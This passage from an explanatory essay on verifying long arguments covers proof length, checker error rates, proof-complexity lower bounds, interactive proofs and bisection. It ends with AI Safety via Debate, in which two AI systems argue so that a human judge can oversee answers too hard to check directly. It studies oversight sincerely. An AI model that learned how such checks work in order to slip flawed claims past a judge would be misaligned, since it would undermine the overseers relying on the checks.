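The last row controls for automated tools. When an author calls a tool, such as one that settles arithmetic questions, it writes a long and often repetitive justification into the proof term. The author can't name a repeated piece inside that justification, so counting it as a missed saving would be unfair. OpenAI's proofs call such tools more often than mathlib's do, and leaving out the proofs that call them narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

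Longer proofs may be harder to organise, so Aryal also compared proofs of similar size. Mathlib proofs still achieved more of the available compression in every size group except the smallest. Another check tested the measuring software against a theorem that limits which claims can create extra work when removed. In the first version of the software, more than half of the relevant mathlib proofs appeared to break this theorem, and Aryal traced the problem to two software errors. This kind of check was especially useful because an AI coding agent had written all the code.

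The possible savings in length are small. By Aryal's averages, converted from logarithms, naming every worthwhile repetition would make a typical OpenAI proof about 8 per cent shorter than the version without claims. The claims already in these proofs could save about 2 per cent. For mathlib, the figures are about 3 per cent and 2 per cent. So mathlib achieves a much higher share of the possible saving mostly because it has less repetition to remove. Aryal also counts only exact repetitions, and therefore misses the savings from a general lemma that a proof applies to several different cases.

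A claim that saves no space may still help a checker. Each intermediate line in the expansion about odd squares supports only one later line, so none would pass Aryal's test, but these lines made the argument easy to check. Even in mathlib, proofs use 74 per cent of their intermediate claims exactly once. Repeating reasoning that could have been stated once is harder to defend, because someone reading the full derivation has to check it twice.

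### Errors over many steps

The more steps a sound argument has, the more likely a checker is to reject it by mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound steps, independently each time, and accepts an argument only if every step passes. A sound argument with 10 steps then passes with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With 100 steps the probability is about 0.37, and with 500 it is below 0.01.

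Extra length does not by itself make a flaw more likely to be missed. Suppose exactly one step is wrong, and the checker misses a wrong step 5 per cent of the time. If the checker stays equally attentive, the chance of missing the flaw is 5 per cent whether the argument has 10 steps or 1,000, because the number of correct steps doesn't affect whether the checker catches the wrong one.

That proviso is hard for people to meet. A referee who spends eight hours on a paper, the low end of the estimate from Greiffenhagen's interviews, has nearly a minute for each of 500 steps. If every step expands into four, the referee has about 14 seconds for each and may start to skim. The added length would then raise the chance of missing a flaw, even though each step had become easier.

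Checking rejected steps a second time reduces the number of wrong rejections. If the second check is independent and just as reliable, the checker wrongly rejects 0.01 per cent of sound steps instead of 1 per cent, and a sound argument with 100 steps passes with probability 0.99. But a wrong step also gets two chances to pass, so the checker misses 9.75 per cent of wrong steps instead of 5 per cent. Second checks are also rarely independent, since a checker who has misunderstood a definition will probably misunderstand it again. Asking for an expansion of the rejected step seems better than rereading it, because the checker gets something new to judge.

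These calculations matter much less for a proof assistant. Lean can run out of time on a step or fail to check it because it is too coarse, but it doesn't become less reliable after 50,000 lines. If it accepts a file today, it should accept the same file tomorrow. A program can therefore check a large expansion with little compute, even if the expansion is useless to a person or a language model.

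### The best size for a step

If smaller steps are easier to judge but more numerous, an intermediate size may be best. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen.

Take an argument that contains N units of reasoning and divide it into steps of size s, which gives N/s steps. Suppose the checker makes a mistake on a sound step with probability e₀ + c·sᵏ. The constant e₀ covers mistakes that can happen on any step, however small, such as misreading a symbol or looking up the wrong reference. The second part grows with the size of the step, and k controls how quickly. The expected number of mistakes is then

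N(e₀/s + c·sᵏ⁻¹).

Larger steps reduce the first part because fewer are needed, but they increase the second part if k is greater than 1. In that case, the total is smallest when sᵏ = e₀/(c(k − 1)).

With e₀ = 0.001, c = 0.0001, k = 2 and N = 1,000, the best size is the square root of 10, or about 3.2:

| Step size | Number of steps | Chance of a mistake on each | Expected mistakes | Chance of no mistakes |
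|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 3.2 | about 316 | 0.20% | 0.63 | 53% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 | 33% |

In this example, asking for the smallest possible steps is as bad as accepting steps of size 10. If k is 1 or less, difficulty grows so slowly with size that larger steps are always better. If e₀ is zero and k is greater than 1, smaller steps are always better. The best size is therefore somewhere in between only if k is greater than 1 and e₀ is greater than zero.

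Under the model, the best step size should also be larger for better checkers. If c falls to a quarter of its value because the checker has become better at following long inferences, the best size doubles to about 6.3. Harder material makes the best size smaller.

If the chance of missing a flaw follows the same formula, smaller steps are always better for catching a single flaw, at least until the checker gets tired. Only the step that contains the flaw matters, and the checker misses the flaw 0.11 per cent of the time at size 1, 0.20 per cent at size 3.2 and 1.1 per cent at size 10. Someone who mainly fears accepting a bad argument should therefore ask for smaller steps than someone who mainly fears rejecting a good one.

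### Experiments on reasoning length

Most of the relevant experiments vary how much reasoning a language model writes before it answers. This tests the prover more than the checker, but the prover faces a similar trade-off. Writing more reasoning lets a model avoid large jumps but also gives it more places to go wrong.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used different prompts to make models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write shorter or longer solutions. For a given question, answers tended to be right when the reasoning was longer than some threshold and wrong when it was shorter. Accuracy depended mainly on length, even when models wrote in bullet points, left out the spaces or reasoned in Chinese.

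Other work finds that accuracy also falls when the reasoning gets too long. Across ten logic and tracking tasks and a range of models, *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that performance peaked at a "critical length" that depended on the task. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a theory of how models split up problems, and predicts that more capable models need less reasoning. This agrees with the simple model above, in which the best step size grows as the checker improves. For the hardest problems in its test, from the AIME mathematics competition, the study found no clear best length, although extra reasoning could still reduce accuracy.

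The largest published effects come from comparing several attempts at the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had models answer each question many times, then compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest attempts with that of a random one. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest attempts were more accurate by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. Across all the benchmarks, the longest were less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

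Longer answers can contain more errors without the length causing them, because difficulty can increase both. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models wrote more, on average, about questions they got wrong, and suggested that these questions were harder. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but a model that makes an early mistake may write a lot while trying to recover from it, in which case the error caused the extra length.

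Length is also a poor measure of step size. A long solution may contain many small steps, a few large ones with a lot of commentary, or several abandoned attempts. Training can make length even less reliable as a measure, since a model rewarded for each correct step may split simple operations into needless pieces, as *ScalePRM* (2025) found.

A more direct approach is to vary how much reasoning a model writes between checks, known as the verification granularity. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) did this with a search method in which a second model, the verifier, helps to choose among partial solutions. The best granularity varied with the ability of the model writing the solutions, the difficulty of the task and the amount of computing available, which is evidence against a single best granularity for everyone. The result is weaker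 evidence about where a verifier's mistakes come from, because each check also uses computing time that the search could have used for more solutions. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) still described the best mix of granularities as an open question.

Sun's comparison comes closer to testing the checker. The requirement to expand each step seemed to replace one wrong acceptance with one wrong rejection. That change is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but the test covered only 21 proofs. A proper test would give one checker the same arguments at several step sizes, with known errors in some of them, and count both kinds of mistake.

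## Valid inferences with no short expansion

Formalising an ordinary proof often makes it several times longer, but a program can usually still check it. Some valid inferences, however, expand into so many lines that no checker could get through them all, even though each line is easy to check.

Expansions are easy to find if length doesn't matter. A claim built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is a *tautology* if it is true whatever values the variables have. A checker can confirm a tautology by trying every combination of values. Each trial is simple, but 20 variables require about a million trials, and 300 require about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker therefore needs a shorter expansion than trying every combination, and whether one exists can depend on which rules and words the checker allows.

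### The pigeonhole principle

If n pigeons occupy n − 1 holes, at least two of them share a hole. Most people find this obvious. To put it to a program that only understands clauses, write p(i, j) for "pigeon i is in hole j", assume the opposite of the principle, and look for a contradiction:

- Every pigeon is in some hole. For each pigeon i, this gives the clause "p(i, 1) or p(i, 2) or … or p(i, n − 1)".
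- No hole has two pigeons. For each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, this gives the clause "not p(i, j) or not p(k, j)".

It takes nine clauses to state that three pigeons fit in two holes with no two sharing a hole, and 490,150 to state the same for 100 pigeons and 99 holes. Resolution is a rule that combines two clauses and drops a variable that appears in one and is negated in the other. It can always derive a contradiction from these clauses, but Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

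Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi gave a shorter proof in *Simplified and Improved Resolution Lower Bounds* (1996). The proof shows that a refutation for n pigeons needs at least 2^(n/20) clauses when n is large. They consider only arrangements in which every hole has exactly one pigeon and one pigeon is left out. In these arrangements, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means the same as "one of the other pigeons is in hole j", so they can rewrite every clause without the word "not".

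Beame and Pitassi first show that every refutation contains a very wide clause. Each clause depends on some number of the "every pigeon is in some hole" assumptions. A starting clause depends on at most one, and the final contradiction depends on all n. When a resolution step combines two clauses, the new clause's number is at most the sum of theirs. The number therefore cannot jump from below n/3 to above 2n/3, so some clause must fall in between. They show that this clause, once rewritten, mentions at least 2n²/9 different pigeon-and-hole pairs.

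Suppose a refutation has fewer than 2^(n/20) wide clauses, where a wide clause mentions at least n²/10 pairs. Some pair must appear in at least a tenth of them. Assigning that pigeon to that hole makes all of those clauses true, so they drop out, leaving a refutation of the problem with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating this removes every wide clause while more than two thirds of the pigeons remain. But any refutation of the smaller problem also needs a very wide clause, and with that many pigeons left, the clause would still mention at least n²/10 pairs. This is a contradiction, so no such refutation exists.

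For 2,000 pigeons, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, or about 10³⁰. Nobody can give a checker every step of a resolution proof that long, even though the claim is true and obvious.

### Letting the prover define new words

Stephen Cook had already avoided this problem in *A Short Proof of the Pigeon Hole Principle Using Extended Resolution* (1976). *Extended resolution* uses the same rule as resolution but also lets the prover introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones.

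Cook's idea is to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. Suppose that n pigeons could fit into n − 1 holes without sharing. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, move it to the hole that the last pigeon has just left. Now n − 1 pigeons fit into n − 2 holes without sharing. The prover describes the new arrangement with a new variable for each remaining pigeon i and hole j:

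q(i, j) means "p(i, j), or both p(i, n − 1) and p(n, j)".

In words, pigeon i is now in hole j either because it was already there or because it came from the last hole and took the last pigeon's place. From this definition, the prover derives the same two kinds of clause for q as for p. For example, two pigeons cannot both be in hole j now, because the original clauses rule out every way this could happen. If neither had moved, they would have shared hole j before. If one had moved, the other would have shared hole j with the last pigeon. If both had moved, they would have shared the last hole.

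The prover then defines another set of variables from q and continues until two pigeons have to fit into one hole, which contradicts the clauses immediately. The number of steps grows roughly as n⁴. For 2,000 pigeons, the prover has to derive about two trillion clauses, with a few steps for each, which a computer could still do.

The new variables are safe because they don't restrict where the pigeons can go. Each placement of the pigeons determines the value of every q. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses the same device to rewrite formulas with long clauses as formulas with at most three alternatives in each clause. The rewritten formula has exactly as many solutions as the original, and its size grows only in proportion to the original's. The checker must confirm that each new name is unused and that its definition doesn't refer to itself, since a prover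 who could define q as "not q" could prove anything.

A checker who accepts only the variables in the original question can therefore force the argument to grow exponentially. The prover's reasoning is valid, and the checker could follow it if the prover were allowed to define a few terms. DRAT and LRAT already permit some steps that do not follow from earlier clauses, including definitions of this kind. Samuel Buss later showed in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (1987) that the prover doesn't need new variables if the checker accepts formulas more complicated than clauses, because such formulas can express counting.

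### What it costs to remove lemmas

Mathematicians also shorten proofs with lemmas, which they prove once and use as often as they like. Logicians call the rule for using a lemma *cut*. If you can prove A, and can prove B with the help of A, the rule lets you conclude B. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that first-order logic can do without this rule, because a mechanical procedure can turn any proof with cuts into one without them. A cut-free proof is attractive to a cautious checker because every formula in it comes from part of the claim itself.

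It can also be enormously longer. Suppose we know that 0 has some property N, and that whenever x has N, so does x + 1. We want to show that a very large number has N. Without lemmas, we apply the rule once for each number on the way. With lemmas, we can define a new property:

A(x) means "for every y, if y has N, then y + 2ˣ has N".

A(0) restates the rule, since 2⁰ = 1. If A(x) holds, so does A(x + 1), because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. So A, like N, holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. We can therefore define B from A as we defined A from N, and so on. Each new level takes a few more lines and makes the number we can reach exponentially larger. With six levels, we can prove that 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits, has N. The proof without lemmas would use the original rule 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ times.

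Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently proved in 1979 that some proofs must become much longer when lemmas are removed. They found families of claims that have short proofs with lemmas. Without lemmas, the shortest proofs of these claims grow like a tower of exponents (2, 2², 2 to the power 2², and so on), with one more level each time the claim gets a little bigger.

Many students learn to test inferences with the tree method, which breaks formulas down into their parts and has no rule for lemmas. In *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984), the logician George Boolos described inferences that have manageable proofs in a system with lemmas, but whose trees are far too large for anyone to draw. He thought that the ability to develop and use intermediate conclusions was an essential feature of good reasoning.

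Someone who says "prove it from scratch, without citing anything" is asking for cuts to be removed. This may be reasonable for one suspicious lemma, but doing it for the whole argument can make a sound proof impossible to check. It is better to ask the prover to state each lemma separately and prove it once.

### Boolos's curious inference

Three years later, in *A Curious Inference* (1987), Boolos gave a single example that fits on a few lines. Here "number" and "+ 1" have no meaning beyond what the premises give them:

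1. For every n, f(n, 1) = 2.
2. For every x, f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. For every n and x, f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. Whenever x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D.

The function grows very fast. The first two premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x. Premise 3 then makes f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ and f(3, x) a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger. The conclusion is still easy to believe, because D holds for 1, it holds for the next number whenever it holds for one, and you could reach f(5, 5) from 1 by counting.

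*First-order logic*, the usual system in textbooks, lets an argument talk about all objects but not about all properties of objects. *Second-order logic* allows both, and turns that informal reason into a short proof:

1. Call a number *reachable* if it has every property that holds for 1 and passes from each x to x + 1.
2. It follows that 1 is reachable, and that if x is reachable, so is x + 1.
3. If x is reachable, so is f(1, x), because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value adds 2.
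4. Suppose that f(n, x) is reachable whenever x is. Then f(n + 1, x) is too, because it starts at 2, and premise 3 gets each later value by applying f(n, …) to the one before.
5. So f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. In particular, f(5, 5) is reachable.
6. By premises 4 and 5, D is one of the properties that every reachable number has. So f(5, 5) has D.

The inference is also valid in first-order logic, so a first-order derivation exists. But Boolos proved that in a standard system, the number of symbols in any such derivation is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of only five twos already equals 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so nobody will ever write the derivation down, even with a computer.

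Boolos took the example as evidence that first-order derivations are a poor model of how people recognise valid inferences. A defender of first-order logic can reply that, with the usual axioms about sets, a first-order checker can define "reachable" and follow the short proof. That seems right, but the checker then has to trust those axioms as well as the five premises. A checker who doubts the axioms cannot check the step, because the direct derivation is too long.

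The short proof depends mainly on having the right definitions. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Christoph Benzmüller, David Fuenmayor, Alexander Steen and Geoff Sutcliffe gave the problem to automatic theorem provers for higher-order logic. Once the researchers had supplied suitable shorthand notation, the provers found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves.

Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. Moving from one level of logic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable bound. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many claims whose shortest proof has some length n at the higher level but is longer than f(n) at the lower level.

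A related construction shows how a stronger theory can make proofs so much shorter. Take a consistent theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let G be a sentence that amounts to "G has no proof in T shorter than a billion symbols". If G had such a short proof, T could also prove that this proof existed, and therefore that G was false, so T would be inconsistent. G is therefore true. T can prove G by checking that no string shorter than a billion symbols is a proof of it, but because G is true, any proof in T must have at least a billion symbols. A theory that also assumes T is consistent can prove G in a few pages by formalizing this argument.

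### Does every tautology have a short proof?

Each of these examples has a short proof once the checker accepts a richer language. Whether some language is rich enough to give every tautology a short proof depends on a condition that Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow identified in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979).

They define a proof system broadly. Any format counts if every tautology has a proof, no other formula does, and a program can check a proof in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. They call a system *polynomially bounded* if every tautology also has a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of the tautology's length. They prove that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

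Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains *NP* as the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check efficiently. Its example is a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. The route certifies that a trip of that length exists, because anyone with the data could check its length. Showing that no shorter route exists took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. The claim that no shorter route exists is a *coNP* claim because, if it were false, a shorter route would be a short certificate of its falsity. If NP = coNP, every true claim of this kind also has a short certificate.

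Checking whether a formula is a tautology is a coNP problem, because one assignment that makes the formula false is enough to refute it. Every other coNP problem can be translated efficiently into this one. So if some proof system had short proofs of all tautologies, every true coNP claim would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and those certificates form a proof system of the kind Cook and Reckhow describe.

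Nobody knows whether NP = coNP. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ. If they do, every proof system, including any that people or AI systems invent in future, will have some tautologies with no short proofs. A proof that they differ would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Eurasia Review notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the P versus NP question as unsolved, and that recent claims about a related algebraic problem do not answer it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported rumours in late November about unpublished results, but nobody can rely on these. Haken's theorem doesn't depend on NP ≠ coNP, but it applies only to resolution. Researchers have long tried to find a similar bound for extended resolution, which is much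 harder.

Typical cases matter more than worst cases to someone checking an argument. Hard cases are common in some settings. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* (1988) that when a formula has randomly chosen clauses, and enough of them to make it contradictory, resolution almost always needs exponentially many steps to refute it. But people don't make arguments by choosing clauses at random, and SAT solvers that essentially use resolution routinely settle industrial problems with millions of clauses.

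Most valid steps that people meet in practice are not worst cases, partly because a prover who has worked out a step has a proof short enough for the prover to manage. This doesn't help the checker if the prover relied on intuition, or is a computer that can work through far more than the checker can read.

### The announcement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers often support claims about hard logical problems with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a problem called *3-SAT*, which Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe as a set of n on/off switches with a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. The question is whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ trials. According to ETH,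 the worst-case time of any algorithm must still grow at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that would refute this, and Anthropic announced another. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any fixed δ > 0 the running time is below 2^(δn) once n is large enough.

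There is good evidence for the result, but the independent review was still under way when Dias and Lima wrote about it. OpenAI had its proof checked in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still enough to refute ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising the review with Ryan Williams, who has long doubted ETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three warned against treating their participation as certification. Brunner and colleagues simply call ETH false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* says the algorithms refute it if the reported bounds hold.

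Even if the algorithms are correct, they will not help anyone check an actual formula soon. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in one of OpenAI's proofs for problems with a limited number of rules per switch. The guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods like Anthropic's bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

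None of this section's results about proof length depends on ETH. Haken, Statman, Orevkov and Boolos proved theirs unconditionally, and Cook and Reckhow proved that two open statements are equivalent. If the new algorithms are correct, they give an upper limit on proof length. The record of a run on a contradictory formula is a proof that a program can check, so such formulas would have proofs shorter than 2^(δn) for any fixed δ, once n is large enough. That limit still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it leaves open whether NP equals coNP. As with the pigeonhole principle, proof length depends on the proof system. Resolution needs time fully exponential in n on the random formulas that Chvátal and Szemerédi studied, so the new algorithms would have to use reasoning that has no short equivalent in resolution.

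People who need an assumption of this kind still have alternatives. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that the exponent cannot be as small as L^(1 − ε) for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms don't save enough time to refute it.

### A 200-terabyte proof

The 200-terabyte DRAT proof by Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a *Pythagorean triple* if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The problem is whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

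The first half of that result has a short certificate, since anyone can check a list of 7,824 colours with a small program. The second half is that no colouring works, and there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings to rule out. This can be written as a SAT problem with one variable for each number, which is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses, that at least one of the numbers is red and that at least one is not. All the triples up to 7,825 give fewer than 19,000 clauses, which fit in a small file.

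The researchers split the problem into about a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. Reading the resulting proof at 20 characters a second without stopping would take a person more than 300,000 years. Asking for smaller steps therefore doesn't help a human checker, even though every step is simple. A program can check them all, but a person who accepts the result is trusting the program and the translation of the problem into clauses.

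Nobody has shown that the proof has to be this long. Someone may find an idea that explains in a few pages why 7,825 is the limit, just as Cook's definitions shortened the pigeonhole proof. The only expansion known so far is too long for people to read.

More recently, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof, because a printed version would be too long for any person to check. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Some of the length may be avoidable, as it was in the sphere-packing proofs, but removing the same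 share of the code would still leave almost seven million lines.

### Asking random questions instead

A checker may not need to read an expansion. In an *interactive proof*, the checker asks the prover questions, chosen partly at random, that a prover making a false claim is very unlikely to answer consistently. The best-known method is the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992).

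Here is a small example. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let

g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1.

The prover claims that adding up g for every combination of x and y equal to 0 or 1 gives 9. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so this is true. The checker could easily add them up directly, but suppose we want it to avoid doing so.

1. The prover leaves x open and adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1. This gives 5X + 2, which it sends to the checker.
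2. The checker puts in X = 0 and X = 1, and gets 2 and 7. These add up to 9, as claimed.
3. The checker picks a number from 0 to 100 at random, say 10, and puts it in for X. The result is 52. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
4. The prover sends 10Y + 21, which is g with x set to 10.
5. The checker puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1, and gets 21 and 31. These add up to 52.
6. The checker picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 91. The checker works out g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 + 1 = 91 for itself and accepts.

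Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 10. It can't send the true formula, 5X + 2, because that would reveal a total of 9. It has to send a different one, such as 6X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10:

| | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 9 | 10 |
| First formula | 5X + 2 | 6X + 2 |
| Value when the checker picks X = 10 | 52 | 62 |
| Second formula | 10Y + 21 | 20Y + 21 |
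| Value when the checker picks Y = 7 | 91 | 60 |
| The checker's own value of g(10, 7) | 91 | 91 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

Each formula describes a straight line, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible inputs. So in the first round, the liar has at most a 1/101 chance that the checker happens to pick the point where the false line agrees with the true one. If that doesn't happen, the liar has another false total to defend and gets one more chance, again of at most 1/101. The liar therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

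The checker must choose each number only after the prover has sent the corresponding formula. If the liar knew that the checker would pick 10, it could send 90X + 61. This gives a total of 10 modulo 101, and at X = 10 it gives the true value, 52, so the liar could answer every later question honestly.

With two variables, the protocol saves nothing. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and a single value of g. If each variable appears in g to at most the second power, the prover sends a quadratic in each round. With a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ in place of 101, a lying prover's chance of success is then below one in 10¹⁶. The prover still has to compute the sums, so the protocol saves only the checker's time.

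To use this on logic, the prover and checker first turn the formula into arithmetic. In an example from Dias and Lima, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃), which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the expressions for all the clauses gives 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up this product over every combination of 0s and 1s counts the solutions. The prover can therefore show that a formula is contradictory by running the sum-check protocol on the claim that the total is 0, with a prime large enough that the true count can't be a nonzero multiple of it. This works even if the contradiction has no short proof.

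Adi Shamir extended this in *IP = PSPACE* (1992), which proved that two classes of problems are the same. *IP* contains the problems for which an exchange like this can convince a checker with limited time of any true "yes" answer, with only a small chance that the checker accepts a false one. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE includes both NP and coNP, so a checker who accepts a tiny chance of error can verify every true coNP claim, whether or not NP = coNP.

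In the early 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several colleagues proved that, for every problem in NP, a prover can rewrite a proof of a "yes" answer so that the checker reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. This result is called the *PCP theorem*. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the test makes the chance of error as small as the checker likes.

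A fixed number of bits is enough because the rewriting spreads out any error. Brunner and colleagues describe a version by Irit Dinur that turns one formula into another that is only slightly longer. If the original has a solution, so does the new formula. Otherwise, every attempted solution breaks at least a fixed fraction of the new formula's clauses. Someone checking a supposed solution can pick a few clauses at random and look up the values of their variables. If the fraction were 1 per cent, a check of 500 random clauses would miss all the broken ones less than 1 per cent of the time.

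These methods need a fully formal claim with algebraic structure, which ordinary reasoning doesn't have. In the sum-check example, the checker asked what happens when x is 10, although x originally stood only for 0 or 1. The formula for g gives an answer, and a lie about the original values would lead to wrong answers for almost every other value of x. A checker has no comparable question to ask about the claim that a policy will reduce poverty or that a passage supports a historian's interpretation.

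An error in an ordinary argument is also confined to the step where it occurs. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who reads ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Someone has to tell the checker where to look, which is the job of the second prover in a debate.

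## Expanding only the part in dispute

A single error in a long argument is much easier to find if two parties have worked through the same problem and reached different answers. The checker can ask both about intermediate steps to find where they first disagree.

### Bisection

Suppose Carol and Dan each add up 14, 27, 9, 33, 18, 41, 6 and 22. Carol gets 170 and Dan gets 180. To find out who is wrong without redoing the whole sum, the checker asks for some of their running totals:

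| Total after | Carol | Dan | Where they first differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers | 83 | 83 | Somewhere in additions 5 to 8 |
| 6 numbers | 142 | 152 | In addition 5 or 6 |
| 5 numbers | 101 | 111 | In addition 5 |

They agree after four numbers and disagree after five, so the checker only has to work out 83 + 18. The sum is 101, so Dan is wrong.

Computer scientists call this method *bisection*. Carol and Dan always agree at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree at its end, and each question halves the stretch. A computation of T steps therefore takes about log₂ T questions, or about 20 for a million steps. The checker then carries out the one step that remains in dispute. Dan gains nothing by inventing totals, because the stretch is halved whether his answer matches Carol's total or differs from it.

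Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how a weak computer can outsource work to servers it doesn't trust. The computer gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. For any efficiently computable function, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on live cloud servers.

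The state of a real computation includes everything in memory, so sending it 20 times would be slow. *Specular* (2022), which applies the idea to blockchains, describes the usual solution. Each server sends a *hash* of the state, a short fingerprint that no other state is likely to share. The hash also stops the server from changing its answer later. Once the dispute is down to one instruction, the client asks for the state before it, checks that state against the hash both servers had agreed on, and runs the instruction. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) reduces the work further. Its referee needs only a record of what the disputed step read and wrote, and enough hashes to show that those values belong to the agreed state.

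The checker can also ask about several points at once. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) gives the number of rounds as log T / log c, where T is the number of steps and c is the number of parts into which each round divides the disputed stretch. With ten parts, a million steps take six rounds instead of 20, but the parties must send more hashes in each round.

When the servers agree, the client accepts their answer without checking anything. The client therefore does very little work when every server is honest, but it will also accept a wrong answer if every server gives it. *Refereed Learning* (2025) relies on the same assumption, that one of two competing provers is honest, to assess machine-learning models more accurately and with fewer resources than a learner could alone.

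The honest server has run the program itself, so it has the correct state for every step and can find the error by comparing its states with the other server's.

### Debates about harder questions

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar for AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two systems argue about the answer to a question too hard for a person to judge. They keep breaking the disputed claim into simpler ones until they reach one the person can judge.

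*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the code by tracing through the function. The second disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library, saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the deployed software uses a different version. The checker can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

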